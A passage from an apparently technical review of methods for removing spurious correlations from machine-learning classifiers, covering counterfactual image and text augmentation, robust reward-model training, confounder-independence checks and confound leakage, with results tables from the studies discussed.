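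Ibrahim and colleagues trained generators on the biased images and produced one new image for each original, with the association reversed, so that the combined training set was balanced. They trained some classifiers with counterfactuals made by encoding and editing real X-rays, and others with images generated from scratch using random noise and the desired attributes. The edits they illustrate add or remove the effusion, so this study also changes the label's own feature instead of the confounder.

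They also compared three ways of treating the other attributes when one changes. The deterministic method keeps them all fixed. The undirected method updates every attribute that is statistically associated with the changed one. The causal method updates only the attributes that the changed one affects, using a graph in which age affects both effusion and lung volume, and effusion reduces lung volume. Sex is an input to the generator but has no arrows to or from these variables.

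The table shows AUROC (%) on test images without the artificial association. Each column heading gives the share of training data that has recorded attributes, followed by the bias level.

| New training images | 100%, 0.5 | 100%, 0.8 | 100%, 0.9 | 100%, 0.95 | 1%, 0.5 | 1%, 0.8 | 1%, 0.9 | 1%, 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 86.4 | 85.1 | 81.8 | 78.3 | 75.6 | 74.7 | 72.8 |
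| Sampled, deterministic | 92.0 | 87.8 | 85.1 | 82.2 | 83.5 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 74.4 |
| Sampled, undirected | 91.0 | 87.4 | 85.2 | 83.6 | 85.0 | 81.8 | 79.3 | 76.1 |
| Sampled, causal | 91.8 | 87.3 | 83.5 | 83.1 | 87.2 | 81.5 | 79.0 | 76.2 |
| Edited, deterministic | 91.2 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.6 | 81.9 | 76.9 | 74.1 | 73.8 |
| Edited, undirected | 91.9 | 87.2 | 86.7 | 84.0 | 83.3 | 78.8 | 77.5 | 75.6 |
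| Edited, causal | 91.6 | 87.6 | 85.0 | 84.3 | 83.7 | 80.4 | 77.7 | 74.7 |

Augmentation usually helped, but it recovered only a small part of the lost performance. With full labels, raising the bias from 0.5 to 0.95 lowered the AUROC by 9.6 points. The best set of edited images recovered 2.5 of these points, and the best set of sampled images recovered 1.8. When sex completely determined the label, every method had an AUROC of about 50 to 53, hardly better than guessing. Such data contain no information that distinguishes the features of sex from those of effusion.

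Edited images had a slight advantage when all the data were labelled and the bias was strong, but sampled images did better when labels were scarce. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between realism and variety. Editing preserves much of a real X-ray, so the results are more realistic, but it can only produce variations on the available images. Sampling produces more varied images. With 1 per cent of the data labelled, sampled images improved the classifier even when the original data had no bias, so some of their benefit in that setting came from having more training data.

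When the undirected method removed an effusion, it also tended to make the patient look younger, because patients without effusion are younger on average. Changing the effusion altered the apparent age by an average of 9.7 years with this method, compared with 3.5 years with the deterministic method and 3.8 with the causal one. The undirected method's images therefore weakened the association between sex and disease but strengthened the one between age and disease.

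The researchers tested their classifiers on MIMIC, a separate collection of X-rays. Without augmentation, AUROC differed by 8.7 points between the best and worst age groups. Edited images reduced this gap to 7.7 points with the undirected method, 6.7 with the causal method and 6.2 with the deterministic one.

However, a causal graph doesn't guarantee that an edit will leave unrelated attributes unchanged. When the researchers changed lung volume, which should have no effect on effusion, the effusion label flipped in about 30 per cent of cases with both the causal and deterministic methods, according to a separate classifier. In an experiment with coloured digits, reversing the arrows in the graph removed the causal method's advantage. If the graph is uncertain, keeping the other attributes fixed may be safer.

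### Counterfactual explanations

Computer vision researchers also use the word "counterfactual" for an image altered until a particular classifier changes its prediction. Such a counterfactual explanation shows what the classifier responds to, but not how a medical image would have looked if the patient had been younger or the hospital had used another scanner. For example, if a classifier recognises cows by the surrounding grass, replacing the grass with sand may change its prediction even though the animal is still a cow.

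The search for a counterfactual image usually aims for a small change and uses a generative model to keep the image realistic. Without the generative model, the search can produce faint noise that changes the classifier's prediction but means nothing to a person.

*Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (Hackstein and Bender, 2025) distinguishes true counterfactuals, which change the feature that determines the correct label, from false counterfactuals, which change only a confounding feature, so that the classifier's new answer is wrong. False counterfactuals reveal a spurious association even if nobody suspected it or recorded the confounder.

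### Correcting a classifier with a teacher

*Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes how to turn these explanations into training data. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people around it. An algorithm alters each training image so that the classifier's answer changes. A teacher, either a person or another program, compares the two images and judges whether the true feature has changed. If it hasn't, the altered image is a false counterfactual and goes into the training set with the original label. The researcher then retrains the classifier and can repeat the process.

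Suppose a classifier has learned to associate blond hair with women. Given a photograph of a blond woman, the algorithm may change the classifier's prediction to "not blond" by giving her a man's face and leaving her hair unchanged. The teacher labels the new image "blond" because the hair is still blond. This adds a blond man to the training set, which lacked such examples.

The 2023 version also keeps true counterfactuals and gives them their new label, while a 2026 version discards them. False counterfactuals matter more for removing the spurious association, because the confounder changes in them while the label stays the same.

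*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with others on several datasets. One consisted of portraits with an added copyright tag, whose visibility depended on whether the person was smiling. Another was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, where the task was to detect cancer and the confounder was the hospital. A third contained 1,507 images of rat ovaries, where the task was to determine the developmental stage of a follicle, the structure that contains an egg cell. The stage depends on the layers of cells around the egg cell, but more developed follicles also tend to be larger, so a classifier can do fairly well using size alone.

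Each test set was split into four groups by label and confounder, and accuracy was averaged across the groups. The first three tasks had 1,000 training images and a strong association between confounder and label.

| Method | Smiling, with tag | Blond hair, with sex | Camelyon17, with hospital | Follicles, with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 51.3 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| Reweighting the last layer | 53.0 | 77.5 | 71.9 | 73.3 |
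| Penalty for using the known confounder | 68.7 | 74.5 | 81.3 | 79.8 |
| Counterfactuals with a teacher | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 83.9 |

The teacher-based method did best on every task except Camelyon17, even though the competing methods received correct confounder labels. It also worked on the smiling task when the tag and the label always went together, whereas the two methods in the middle rows can't be used then. The teacher supplies information that is missing from the training data, and the chest X-ray generators had no such information at the highest bias level.

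Accuracy depends heavily on which algorithm alters the images. When Bender and colleagues replaced theirs with three earlier ones on Camelyon17, accuracy was 55.3, 48.4 and 50.8 per cent, no better than the original classifier's and sometimes worse.

In Hackstein and Bender's study, the spurious associations came from having too few examples of one label. If an irrelevant feature is present in half of all images, the probability that it has the same value in all n examples of the rare label is 2^(1−n). For ten examples this is 1 in 512, so in images with thousands of features, several may match the label by chance. With 200 examples of one label and 2,000 of the other, the teacher-based method raised the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 85.0 to 88.0 per cent for smiling and from 92.7 to 93.6 per cent for Camelyon17. Hackstein and Bender had removed the differences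 between hospitals from the Camelyon17 data, so the second result does not show whether the method can correct for them.

### Faster edits and fewer judgements

The best algorithm in the 2025 comparison is slow because it runs a separate search for each image. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) avoids the search by editing embeddings from a large pretrained network, such as CLIP. The method finds directions in the embedding space that correspond to features like hair colour or sex, moves an image's embedding along one of them, and uses a diffusion model to turn the result back into an image. On simple synthetic images, the method produced about 48 counterfactuals per second, compared with about one every 50 seconds for the earlier algorithm.

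They report improvement as gain, which Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, define as the share of the remaining errors that the correction removes:

gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

Accuracy is again the average across the four groups. For the blond hair task in 2025, it rose from 72.7 to 79.1 per cent, which is a 23 per cent reduction in error.

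In the 2026 experiments, sex predicted hair colour in 98 per cent of the CelebA training images, and the hospital predicted cancer in all the Camelyon17 training images. The new method gained 35.5 per cent on CelebA, and the earlier algorithm gained 23.4. On Camelyon17 the new method gained 35.0 per cent and the earlier algorithm 22.2, but the new method's results varied widely between runs and the earlier algorithm had only one run. On the synthetic images, the earlier algorithm, though slow, was still better, gaining 90.6 per cent against 77.0.

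The new method also allows the teacher to judge a whole direction at once. With 20 directions, three classifiers to correct and 50 images for each combination, this takes 20 decisions, compared with 3,000 for judging every image. Judging directions worked well on the synthetic images. On CelebA, it reduced the gain from 32.7 to 20.9 per cent, because some directions mixed several features and a single judgement accepted or rejected all their images.

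Bender and colleagues compared their method with projecting the confounder's direction out of the embedding, much as linear concept removal does. For a linear classifier on CelebA, the gain was 22.6 per cent with projection and 70.6 per cent with retraining on counterfactuals. They explain that the embedding represents the same concept in several places, so removing one direction leaves much of the concept in the embedding.

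### What the teacher must know

The teacher must be able to tell whether the feature that determines the label has changed, but doesn't need to know the confounder. Almost anyone can judge this for hair colour, but tissue images require someone who can recognise cancer cells in an altered picture. That person doesn't need to know how the hospitals' staining methods differ.

The classifier's performance depends on the teacher that accepts or rejects the synthetic images. In 2025, Bender and colleagues showed that a teacher that chose at random reduced performance to chance. A human teacher improved performance, as did a program with information about which parts of each image were relevant. The best teacher was an "oracle", another classifier trained on data without the artificial association.

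Most of the published results, including the 2025 table and the main gains from 2026, use such an oracle classifier. Anyone who had this oracle could use it in place of the faulty classifier. The results therefore show what the method can do with very good feedback, and it may work less well with feedback from real experts. For example, a doctor who shares the faulty classifier's mistaken association would approve the counterfactuals that the method needs to correct.

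In one test on ordinary photographs, the paper's first author acted as the teacher. A classifier that distinguished freight cars from passenger cars relied partly on visible railway tracks. After correction, its average group accuracy rose from 96.4 to 97.2 per cent. This improvement is based on very few images, because the groups with tracks contained only 28 freight cars and 17 passenger cars, and the classifier had misclassified one image in each before the correction.

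In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025) alter images until a classifier predicts a chosen class, then train another classifier on the altered images with that class as the label, even when it is wrong. They use no teacher, so an image of a water bird altered until the classifier predicts "land bird" is labelled "land bird". Teacher-based correction would label the same image "water bird" if the bird itself hadn't changed.

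The method was tested on Waterbirds, a dataset in which water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. Compared with ordinary training, it raised accuracy in the group where the classifier did worst from 65.0 to 76.1 per cent, but lowered overall accuracy from 87.6 to 86.5 per cent.

The wrong labels are less damaging than they seem because Sadiku and colleagues chose the target answers at random, so only the alteration predicts the training label, not the original bird or background. The researchers also required the altered image to resemble real images of the target class and to differ from the original in few pixels, which may favour changes to the bird over changes to the whole background. But if the first classifier relied mainly on water and the alterations added or removed it, the second classifier would learn the same association. Training on less realistic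 alterations gave at most 63.0 per cent accuracy in the worst group, lower than with ordinary training.

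## Counterfactual text made by people and language models

Text is easier to edit than an image, because a person can change a few words by hand and a language model can do the same from written instructions. Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative. Its training data contain 100 reviews of horror films, 80 of them negative, and 100 reviews of romantic films, 20 of them negative. Genre is the confounder, and the classifier may learn to treat the word "horror" as a sign of a negative review.

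An editor can change the negative review "A dull horror film with a predictable ending" in two ways:

| Kind of edit | New review | New label |
|---|---|---|
| Label-flipping: change the opinion, keep the genre | A gripping horror film with a surprising ending | Positive |
| Label-keeping: change the genre, keep the opinion | A dull romantic film with a predictable ending | Negative |

Adding one edited copy of every review breaks the association between genre and label, whether the edits flip the label or keep it. With label-flipping edits, the 80 negative horror reviews gain 80 positive copies and the 20 positive ones gain 20 negative copies. With label-keeping edits, the horror reviews gain copies of the 20 negative and 80 positive reviews of romantic films, rewritten to be about horror films. Either way, half of the resulting 200 horror reviews are negative.

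A label-flipping edit breaks the association between the label and everything the editor leaves alone, including confounders nobody has noticed, whereas a label-keeping edit breaks only the label's association with the attribute it changes. If horror reviews also tend to mention low budgets, and the editor changes only the genre, mentions of low budgets will still predict a negative label. But label-keeping edits preserve all the evidence of the reviewer's opinion, while label-flipping edits make any of that evidence the editor missed seem irrelevant to the label.

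### Reviews edited by people

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping each review coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. The workers received $0.65 per revision, and the whole study, which also covered pairs of sentences, cost about $10,800.

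The table gives accuracy in per cent for a simple linear classifier and for BERT.

| Training reviews | Linear, original reviews | Linear, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

The linear classifier trained on original reviews was about as accurate as guessing on the edited ones. It had given large weights to words like "horror" and "romantic", which stopped predicting the label once the training data included the edited reviews.

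The same workers edited both the training and test reviews, so a model could also have done well on the edited test reviews by learning the workers' habits. Text from other sources is a better test. Replacing half of BERT's 3,400 training reviews with edited ones raised its accuracy from 80.0 to 85.1 per cent on Amazon reviews, from 79.3 to 82.9 on Twitter posts and from 85.3 to 89.4 on Yelp reviews.

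Results were less encouraging for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that adding edited pairs was no better than adding a similar number of ordinary pairs and could make models less robust on difficult examples.

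Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, attribute this to the features that editors leave unchanged. In their example, the first sentence describes a woman standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The second, "The two children near the lady are eating something", follows from it. An editor can create a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". A model trained on many such edits learns to compare the verbs and may miss a contradiction created by changing "two" to "three".

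Suppose the label is +1 or −1, with both equally common, and a relevant feature averages m for the first label and −m for the second. Its covariance with the label is m. If the editor flips the label by changing some other feature, the relevant feature keeps its value but gets the opposite label, so its covariance with the label is −m among the edited copies. Over the originals and copies together, the covariance is zero. The feature now looks like a spurious one, and Joshi and He's linear model gives it no weight. They show that if the edited features carry too little of the relevant information, the resulting model can be worse than one trained without edits.

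They tested this with RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. They trained each model on 1,400 sentence pairs, and the table shows each model's accuracy in per cent on three kinds of edit.

| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Pairs with replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Pairs with inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |

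Training on one kind of edit improved performance on that kind but worsened it on the others. Training on edits that replaced longer phrases carried over better to other kinds. In a question-answering task, however, training on replaced words helped with every kind of edit tested. How narrow the edits are therefore matters more than the fact that they flip the label.

The workers also strengthened a spurious association. They often created contradictions by inserting words like "not", so negation predicted contradiction more strongly in the edited data than in the original. On a test designed to catch models that rely on negation, accuracy was 57.5 per cent after training on ordinary pairs and 49.6 per cent after training on edited ones.

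### Clinical notes by another author

The person who writes a clinical note can be a confounder. Patients with certain conditions go to certain doctors and nurses, whose writing styles differ, so a classifier may learn to recognise a condition by the style of the person who usually treats it. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, try to break this association by estimating what each note would have looked like if someone else had written it. This is a label-keeping edit, since the patient's condition stays the same.

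Their causal graph resembles the clinic's, with the author as the confounder, and only the association between condition and author changes from hospital to hospital. They also assume that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of author is unrelated to what each author would have written. Without these records, a model can mistake content that depends on a doctor's patients for part of the doctor's style. If one doctor mostly treats people with high blood pressure and always writes down the reading, a model imitating that doctor might invent a reading for somebody else's patient.

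Their main experiments edit embeddings of the notes, not the words. They use each patient's last progress note, written during the stay, and the discharge summary written at the end. To estimate patient i's summary as author c would have written it, they find a patient j with the same condition, similar medications and laboratory results, and the same author for the progress note, whose summary c did write. They then calculate

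estimated summary for i = progress note of i + (summary of j − progress note of j)

Economists call this approach difference-in-differences. It requires that the change from progress note to summary depend only on the author and the matched characteristics. Matching on the condition has the same purpose as including severity in the clinic's regression.

Feder and colleagues trained their models on MIMIC-III, which contains more than two million notes from a Boston hospital, and tested them on records from other institutions. For finding medical conditions in the notes, their matched method raised precision by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8 compared with ordinary training. For finding personal details that remained after names and addresses were removed, it raised the F1 score at the other institutions from 66.9 to 71.9. Reweighting the training notes gave 70.0. Adding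 notes written by a language model without matching gave 66.5, slightly worse than adding none. At the original hospital, the matched method made almost no difference.

One experiment used GPT-4 to rewrite restaurant reviews. The training reviews were selected so that mentioning food had a correlation of 0.72 with the rating. GPT-4 received each review with a matched review that differed in whether it mentioned food, and rewrote the first in the style of the second. Accuracy when this association changed rose from 64 to 75 per cent, compared with 68 for reweighting and 70 for rewriting that didn't require a difference in food mentions. The comparison between the two kinds of rewriting somewhat favours the full method, because it produced 2,537 new reviews and the other only 926.

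Their simulations suggest that the edits don't have to be perfect. With 600 training examples and a strong spurious association, moving the confounded features only about a fifth of the correct distance still gave better results than reweighting. Reweighting did better than these poor edits when there was much more training data, because more data reduces its errors but not the errors in the edits.

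### Editing statements instead of sentences

Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *COBA*, use a language model to make label-flipping edits, but without trying to keep the changes small. Their method, CoBA, breaks a text into triples of subject, predicate and object. "The script is witty, and this is a horror film" would become (the script, is, witty) and (this, is, a horror film). It then works as follows:

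1. Train several classifiers on the original data and find the words that influence each one's prediction most.
2. Treat the words that matter to a majority of the classifiers as genuine evidence for the label, and the words that matter only to a minority as spurious.
3. Have the language model change the triples that contain genuine evidence so that the opposite label applies. Leave the triples with spurious words as they are.
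4. Shuffle the remaining triples, delete a few at random, and have the language model turn the result back into text.

In the example, "witty" might become "clumsy" while "horror" stays, which would make the new review negative. The researcher can also add known spurious words to the list, and the method swaps gendered words to reduce gender bias.

CoBA raised BERT's accuracy from 91.5 to 95.4 per cent on film reviews and from 86.2 to 90.1 per cent on sentence pairs. On the human-edited test reviews from Kaushik and colleagues, accuracy rose from 52.3 to 87.2 per cent. AutoCAD, an earlier automatic method that makes minimal edits, reached 86.1 per cent, so most of this gain doesn't depend on the triples. CoBA also lowered BERT's scores on two measures of gender bias, where 50 means no preference, from 58.6 and 59.7 to 51.4 and 52.0.

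The majority vote is the weakest part of the method. All the classifiers learn from the same data, so if "horror" strongly predicts a negative label, most of them will rely on it. CoBA would then treat it as genuine evidence and might make reviews positive by turning horror films into romantic ones, which would strengthen the association it should remove. The vote works better for weaker associations that only some classifiers pick up. Jin and colleagues did find that the classifiers differed a lot, with only 7 to 27 per cent of the five most important words common to all four, depending on the dataset and how importance was measured.

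### Reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. If the preferred answers also tend to be longer or better formatted, the reward model may learn to reward length or formatting, and the language model will then learn to write longer or better formatted answers.

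*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a method that adds two kinds of edited pairs to the training data. Crome doesn't require anyone to list the spurious attributes in advance.

First, a language model lists the qualities that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of these qualities, while trying to keep everything else the same. Suppose the question is why ice floats, and a good answer is that water expands when it freezes. In the degraded version, "expands" might become "contracts". The two answers have the same length and style, so the reward model can learn to prefer the first only from the difference in accuracy.

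Many rewrites also change something irrelevant. For example, a clearer answer may be longer, so the reward model could still learn to prefer length. The second step therefore takes pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, and attaches them to an unrelated question, such as how to bake bread. Neither answer is useful for that question, so the pair counts as a tie, no matter how much the answers differ in length or style.

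Finally, Srivastava and colleagues keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on these together with the original data. If R₁ and R₂ are the scores of two answers, the model's probability that the first is better is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₂ − R₁) × −1)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

When a pair has a known winner, the winner is listed first and the training loss is −log p. For a tie, the loss is −½(log p + log(1 − p)), which is lowest when p is one half and the scores are equal.

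The table compares Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also uses answers to unrelated questions. It shows each model's accuracy in per cent on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models choose the better answer. All three models started from Gemma-2-9B and compared two answers directly.

| Method | Average | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
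| Ordinary training | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Across three starting models and two types of reward model, Crome's average was 1.1 to 5.5 points higher than RRM's. Crome consistently improved on RRM in safety and reasoning, but did worse on difficult chat questions in three of the six comparisons. On a test that rewords or reformats answers without changing their meaning, the Gemma-2-9B version did better than the others on 21 of 23 kinds of change.

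The tied pairs train the model to ignore spurious attributes only when both answers are useless, so it isn't obvious that this should carry over to answers that address the question. The experiments suggest that it does, at least in part, because every version with tied pairs did better on average than the version without them. A mathematical analysis in the same paper offers less support because it assumes perfect edits and spurious attributes that don't change with quality. The example of the clearer, longer answer violates the second assumption.

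### Edits that change too much

All of these methods require an edit to change one thing and leave the rest alone. Language models can fail at this, much as image generators do when they inherit the confounding in their training data. Feder and colleagues illustrate their method with an invented discharge summary for a patient with pneumonia, which GPT-4 rewrote in another doctor's style. The rewritten note is shorter and leaves out the patient's high blood pressure and chest X-ray findings. A pneumonia classifier could still use the note, but the original label would be wrong for a classifier that detects high blood pressure.

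Shorter text isn't the only problem. Srivastava and colleagues tried using paraphrases as tied pairs and warn that a paraphrase can accidentally change the content. Jin and colleagues say they didn't extensively check whether their language model broke up and rebuilt the texts accurately.

Researchers increasingly build checks into the editing. *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration* (2025) gives the language model a list of clinical terms that it must keep word for word. *VoirDire* (2026) limits length and shared wording, and its instructions for shortening Yelp reviews require the model to keep every fact, number, name and claim. These rules could still allow changes in meaning. Shortening "really, really awful" to "awful" removes no facts, but the repetition may be what distinguishes a one-star review from a two-star review.

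Removing an attribute from a text can be harder than adding one. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), language models graded rewrites from 1 to 10. When a model had only an instruction to rewrite the text, its rewrites averaged 9.4 for adding an attribute and 8.0 for removing one. A method that first located the relevant evidence in the text raised these scores to 9.6 and 9.3. A second grader gave a similar ranking. These grades measure overall quality, so a fluent rewrite with one missing fact might still earn a high grade.

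*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on how much imperfect edits matter. Its method edits new cases instead of the training data. To decide whether a biography describes an attorney or a paralegal, it averages the classifier's predictions for a version about a man and a version about a woman, so gender can't affect the result if the edits are perfect. For example, if the classifier gives a 90 per cent chance of "paralegal" for the woman and 30 per cent for the man, the answer is 60 per cent, whichever version was the original.

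Six language models were trained on data in which 95 per cent of the attorneys were men and 95 per cent of the paralegals were women, then tested on data with the association reversed. Their average AUROC was 0.27 without counterfactual editing, far worse than guessing, and 0.91 with it. Training on balanced data gave 0.94. When the association was the same in the test data, editing lowered the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.91, as adjustment usually does.

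If the edits were perfect, these results would be identical whatever the original mix of men and women. The AUROC was 0.912 or 0.913 in all three test populations, which suggests that little trace of the original gender remained in the edited versions. This comparison can't detect a mistake that the editor makes in both directions, such as dropping the same job duty from every biography.

The texts were also strictly screened. One language model made the edits under instructions to change nothing else, even awkward phrasing. Another judged the results, and automatic checks rejected any version that changed the length too much. The test set included only paralegals whose biographies the first model could rewrite as male, female and neutral. Changing names and pronouns is also a much smaller task than imitating another doctor's style, so the result is weak evidence of how well a language model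 would rewrite a clinical note.

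## Testing whether the confounder's influence is gone

Leftover confounding usually improves predictions for patients similar to those in the training data, so accuracy on such patients can't show whether an adjustment worked. For anticausal tasks, Chaibub Neto instead checks whether predictions are independent of the confounder given the outcome, as the causal graph implies they should be after a successful adjustment.

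### Deriving and computing the check

With counterfactual scores, the only path from age to the prediction is A → Y → X_c → prediction. Comparing patients of equal severity blocks this path, so their ages should be unrelated to their predictions. If selection created the association between age and severity, the path is A → S ← Y → X_c → prediction, and holding severity fixed blocks it too. With raw scores or a failed adjustment, the path A → X → prediction does not pass through severity, so holding severity fixed leaves it active.

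The clinic can measure what remains with the partial correlation between prediction (P) and age at fixed severity:

(r_PA − r_PY × r_AY) / √((1 − r_PY²)(1 − r_AY²))

Each r is an ordinary correlation. With a single input, the prediction is a positive multiple of the score, so it has the same correlations as the score. For raw scores, the formula gives (0.70 − 0.74 × 0.6)/0.538 = 0.48. For counterfactual scores, the numerator is 0.387 − 0.645 × 0.6 = 0.

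The graph also implies that the other five relations among the three variables are not zero:

| Correlation between | Raw score | Counterfactual score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and severity | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Prediction and age | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Age and severity | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Prediction and severity, at fixed age | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Prediction and age, at fixed severity | 0.48 | 0 | −0.38 |
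| Age and severity, at fixed prediction | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Only the counterfactual score has its zero in the right row. Residuals fail by design, so Chaibub Neto doesn't apply the check to them.

The clinic needs enough test patients of known severity for this. If the adjustment left a quarter of age's direct effect in the scores, the partial correlation would be 0.13. With 100 test patients, the standard error is about 0.10, so the clinic could easily miss a correlation of that size. With 1,000 patients, the standard error falls to about 0.03.

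### Misspecified fits in simulation

Chaibub Neto applied the check to his simulations with a continuous outcome. The partial correlations from 1,000 simulated datasets clustered tightly around 0 when the regression equations were correct, but spread widely when the true effects were squared. This spread showed that the linear adjustment had left confounding in many of the datasets. Additive models brought most of the correlations back towards 0.

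Ordinary partial correlations would have missed the squared effects. Least squares makes the regression's residuals uncorrelated with age and severity in the training data, so the ordinary partial correlation there is exactly 0, even if the equation is wrong. If the final model is linear and the test patients come from the same population, it will also be close to 0 in a large test set. Chaibub Neto presumably used rank correlations, as did *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the check. A rank correlation compares the order of the values, so it can detect a curved relation that keeps rising or keeps falling.

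Rank correlations can also miss a U-shaped relation, so Chaibub Neto and colleagues recommend a second test, based on distance correlation, whenever the rank correlation finds no association. In their study of 3,944 people, 796 of whom had Parkinson's disease, they weighted the data to separate age from diagnosis. Rank correlations then detected no remaining association in a few of the 30 random splits, but distance correlation detected one in all 30. A partial distance correlation of zero still doesn't strictly guarantee independence.

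This check replaced an earlier one, which shuffled outcomes among people with the same confounder value and attributed the remaining association to the confounder. At the clinic, the remaining association would be 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, although the spurious part is only 0.24. Even if age had no direct effect on the score, the remaining association would be 0.18, because the shuffling also preserves signs of disease that correlate with age.

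### What a partial correlation of zero can hide

The partial correlation can be 0 even when colour still has an effect, because it averages over the labels and opposite effects cancel. This happens in the earlier example of a network unit that responded only to red images with label 1, where the linear adjustment left colour with opposite effects for the two labels. Computing the correlation separately for each label would reveal both effects. In all six test sets of the coloured-digit experiment, Chaibub Neto found partial correlations near 0 with adjusted features and far from 0 without adjustment. This is good evidence that the adjustment removed colour's average effect, but it doesn't rule out opposite effects for the two labels.

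The check also cannot detect the influence of an unrecorded confounder. In the earlier example with smoking, the adjusted score has a partial correlation of 0 with age, even though 0.19 of its covariance with severity is spurious.

The check also assumes the causal graph is correct and doesn't test it. In the earlier example where blood pressure causes heart damage, the wrongly adjusted input passes with a partial correlation of 0, while the right one fails with −0.43. The check can't distinguish a confounder from a mediator either.

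### Confound leakage

In the Parkinson's study, regressing age out of each feature raised the AUROC of the random forests (which combine many decision trees), but the tests showed that their predictions still depended on age. The four features that had mattered least to the forest became the four most important, and they had the strongest nonlinear association with age. One of them, a binary feature, had zero correlation with age after residualization but contained more information about age than before.

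Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, studied this problem systematically. It arises most simply when both the feature and the confounder have two values. Suppose 30 per cent of younger patients and 31 per cent of older ones have a tremor, recorded as 0 or 1:

1. A regression of tremor on age group predicts 0.30 for younger patients and 0.31 for older ones.
2. Subtracting these predictions gives younger patients a value of −0.30 or 0.70, and older patients −0.31 or 0.69.
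3. The feature now has four values instead of two, and each value occurs in only one age group.
4. A decision tree, which splits cases by asking whether a feature exceeds some threshold, can separate the four values and recover the age group exactly.
5. If age group predicts the diagnosis, the tree can use it.

The original feature contained almost no information about age, so the information came from the adjustment. A linear model can't extract this information because it gives the feature a single weight and the average residual is 0 in both groups.

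Rounded numbers can leak in the same way, and skewed features can leak through their shape. Subtracting each group's mean aligns the means, but it may reduce the overlap between the bulk of the two distributions. In one simulation, a feature had one narrow peak in one group and two peaks in the other. Residualization moved the narrow peak into the gap between the other group's peaks. Although the feature was related to the target only through the confounder, the share of variance that a decision tree explained rose from 29 to 42 per cent.

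Hamdan and colleagues tested how severe leakage could be by using the target itself as the confounder. The target was whether a bank's customer would open a term deposit. Regressing it out of the features should have made prediction harder, but a small decision tree's AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.98. The adjusted features still had a median correlation of 0.99 with the originals. The researchers then shuffled each feature among the customers to destroy its relation to the target. With shuffled features, the AUROC was 0.48 before adjustment and 0.99 after, so the adjustment must have supplied the information. This case is deliberately extreme, because adjusting a test customer's features required knowing whether that customer had opened a deposit.

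Across ten benchmark datasets, the same procedure improved predictions in eight with decision trees and in seven each with random forests and small neural networks. Linear models showed no leakage. With simulated confounders whose correlation with the target ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, random forests improved in five of the ten datasets. More features made leakage worse in simulations.

In a clinical example, a random forest detected attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from 6,016 speech features of 126 people with an AUROC of 0.71. Regressing out age, sex, education and a depression score raised the AUROC to 0.86, and regressing out depression alone raised it to 0.91. When the features were shuffled and depression was regressed out, the AUROC was still 0.84. The correlation between depression and the diagnosis was 0.61, so a doctor using this model might diagnose ADHD in people who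 have depression but not ADHD.

A rise in accuracy doesn't prove leakage, because removing a confounder can also reveal real signal. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* (2025) reports slightly better predictions of cognitive test scores after removing sex, age and education, and attributes the improvement to leakage. This is plausible because the study had many features and its confounders were strongly related to the scores, but repeating the analysis with shuffled features would give better evidence. In an earlier version of their paper, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) also tried to predict the target from the part of each feature that the regression removes. This test is less useful because the removed part is a function of the confounder, so it can predict the target well whether or not anything leaked.

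### Leakage from counterfactual inputs

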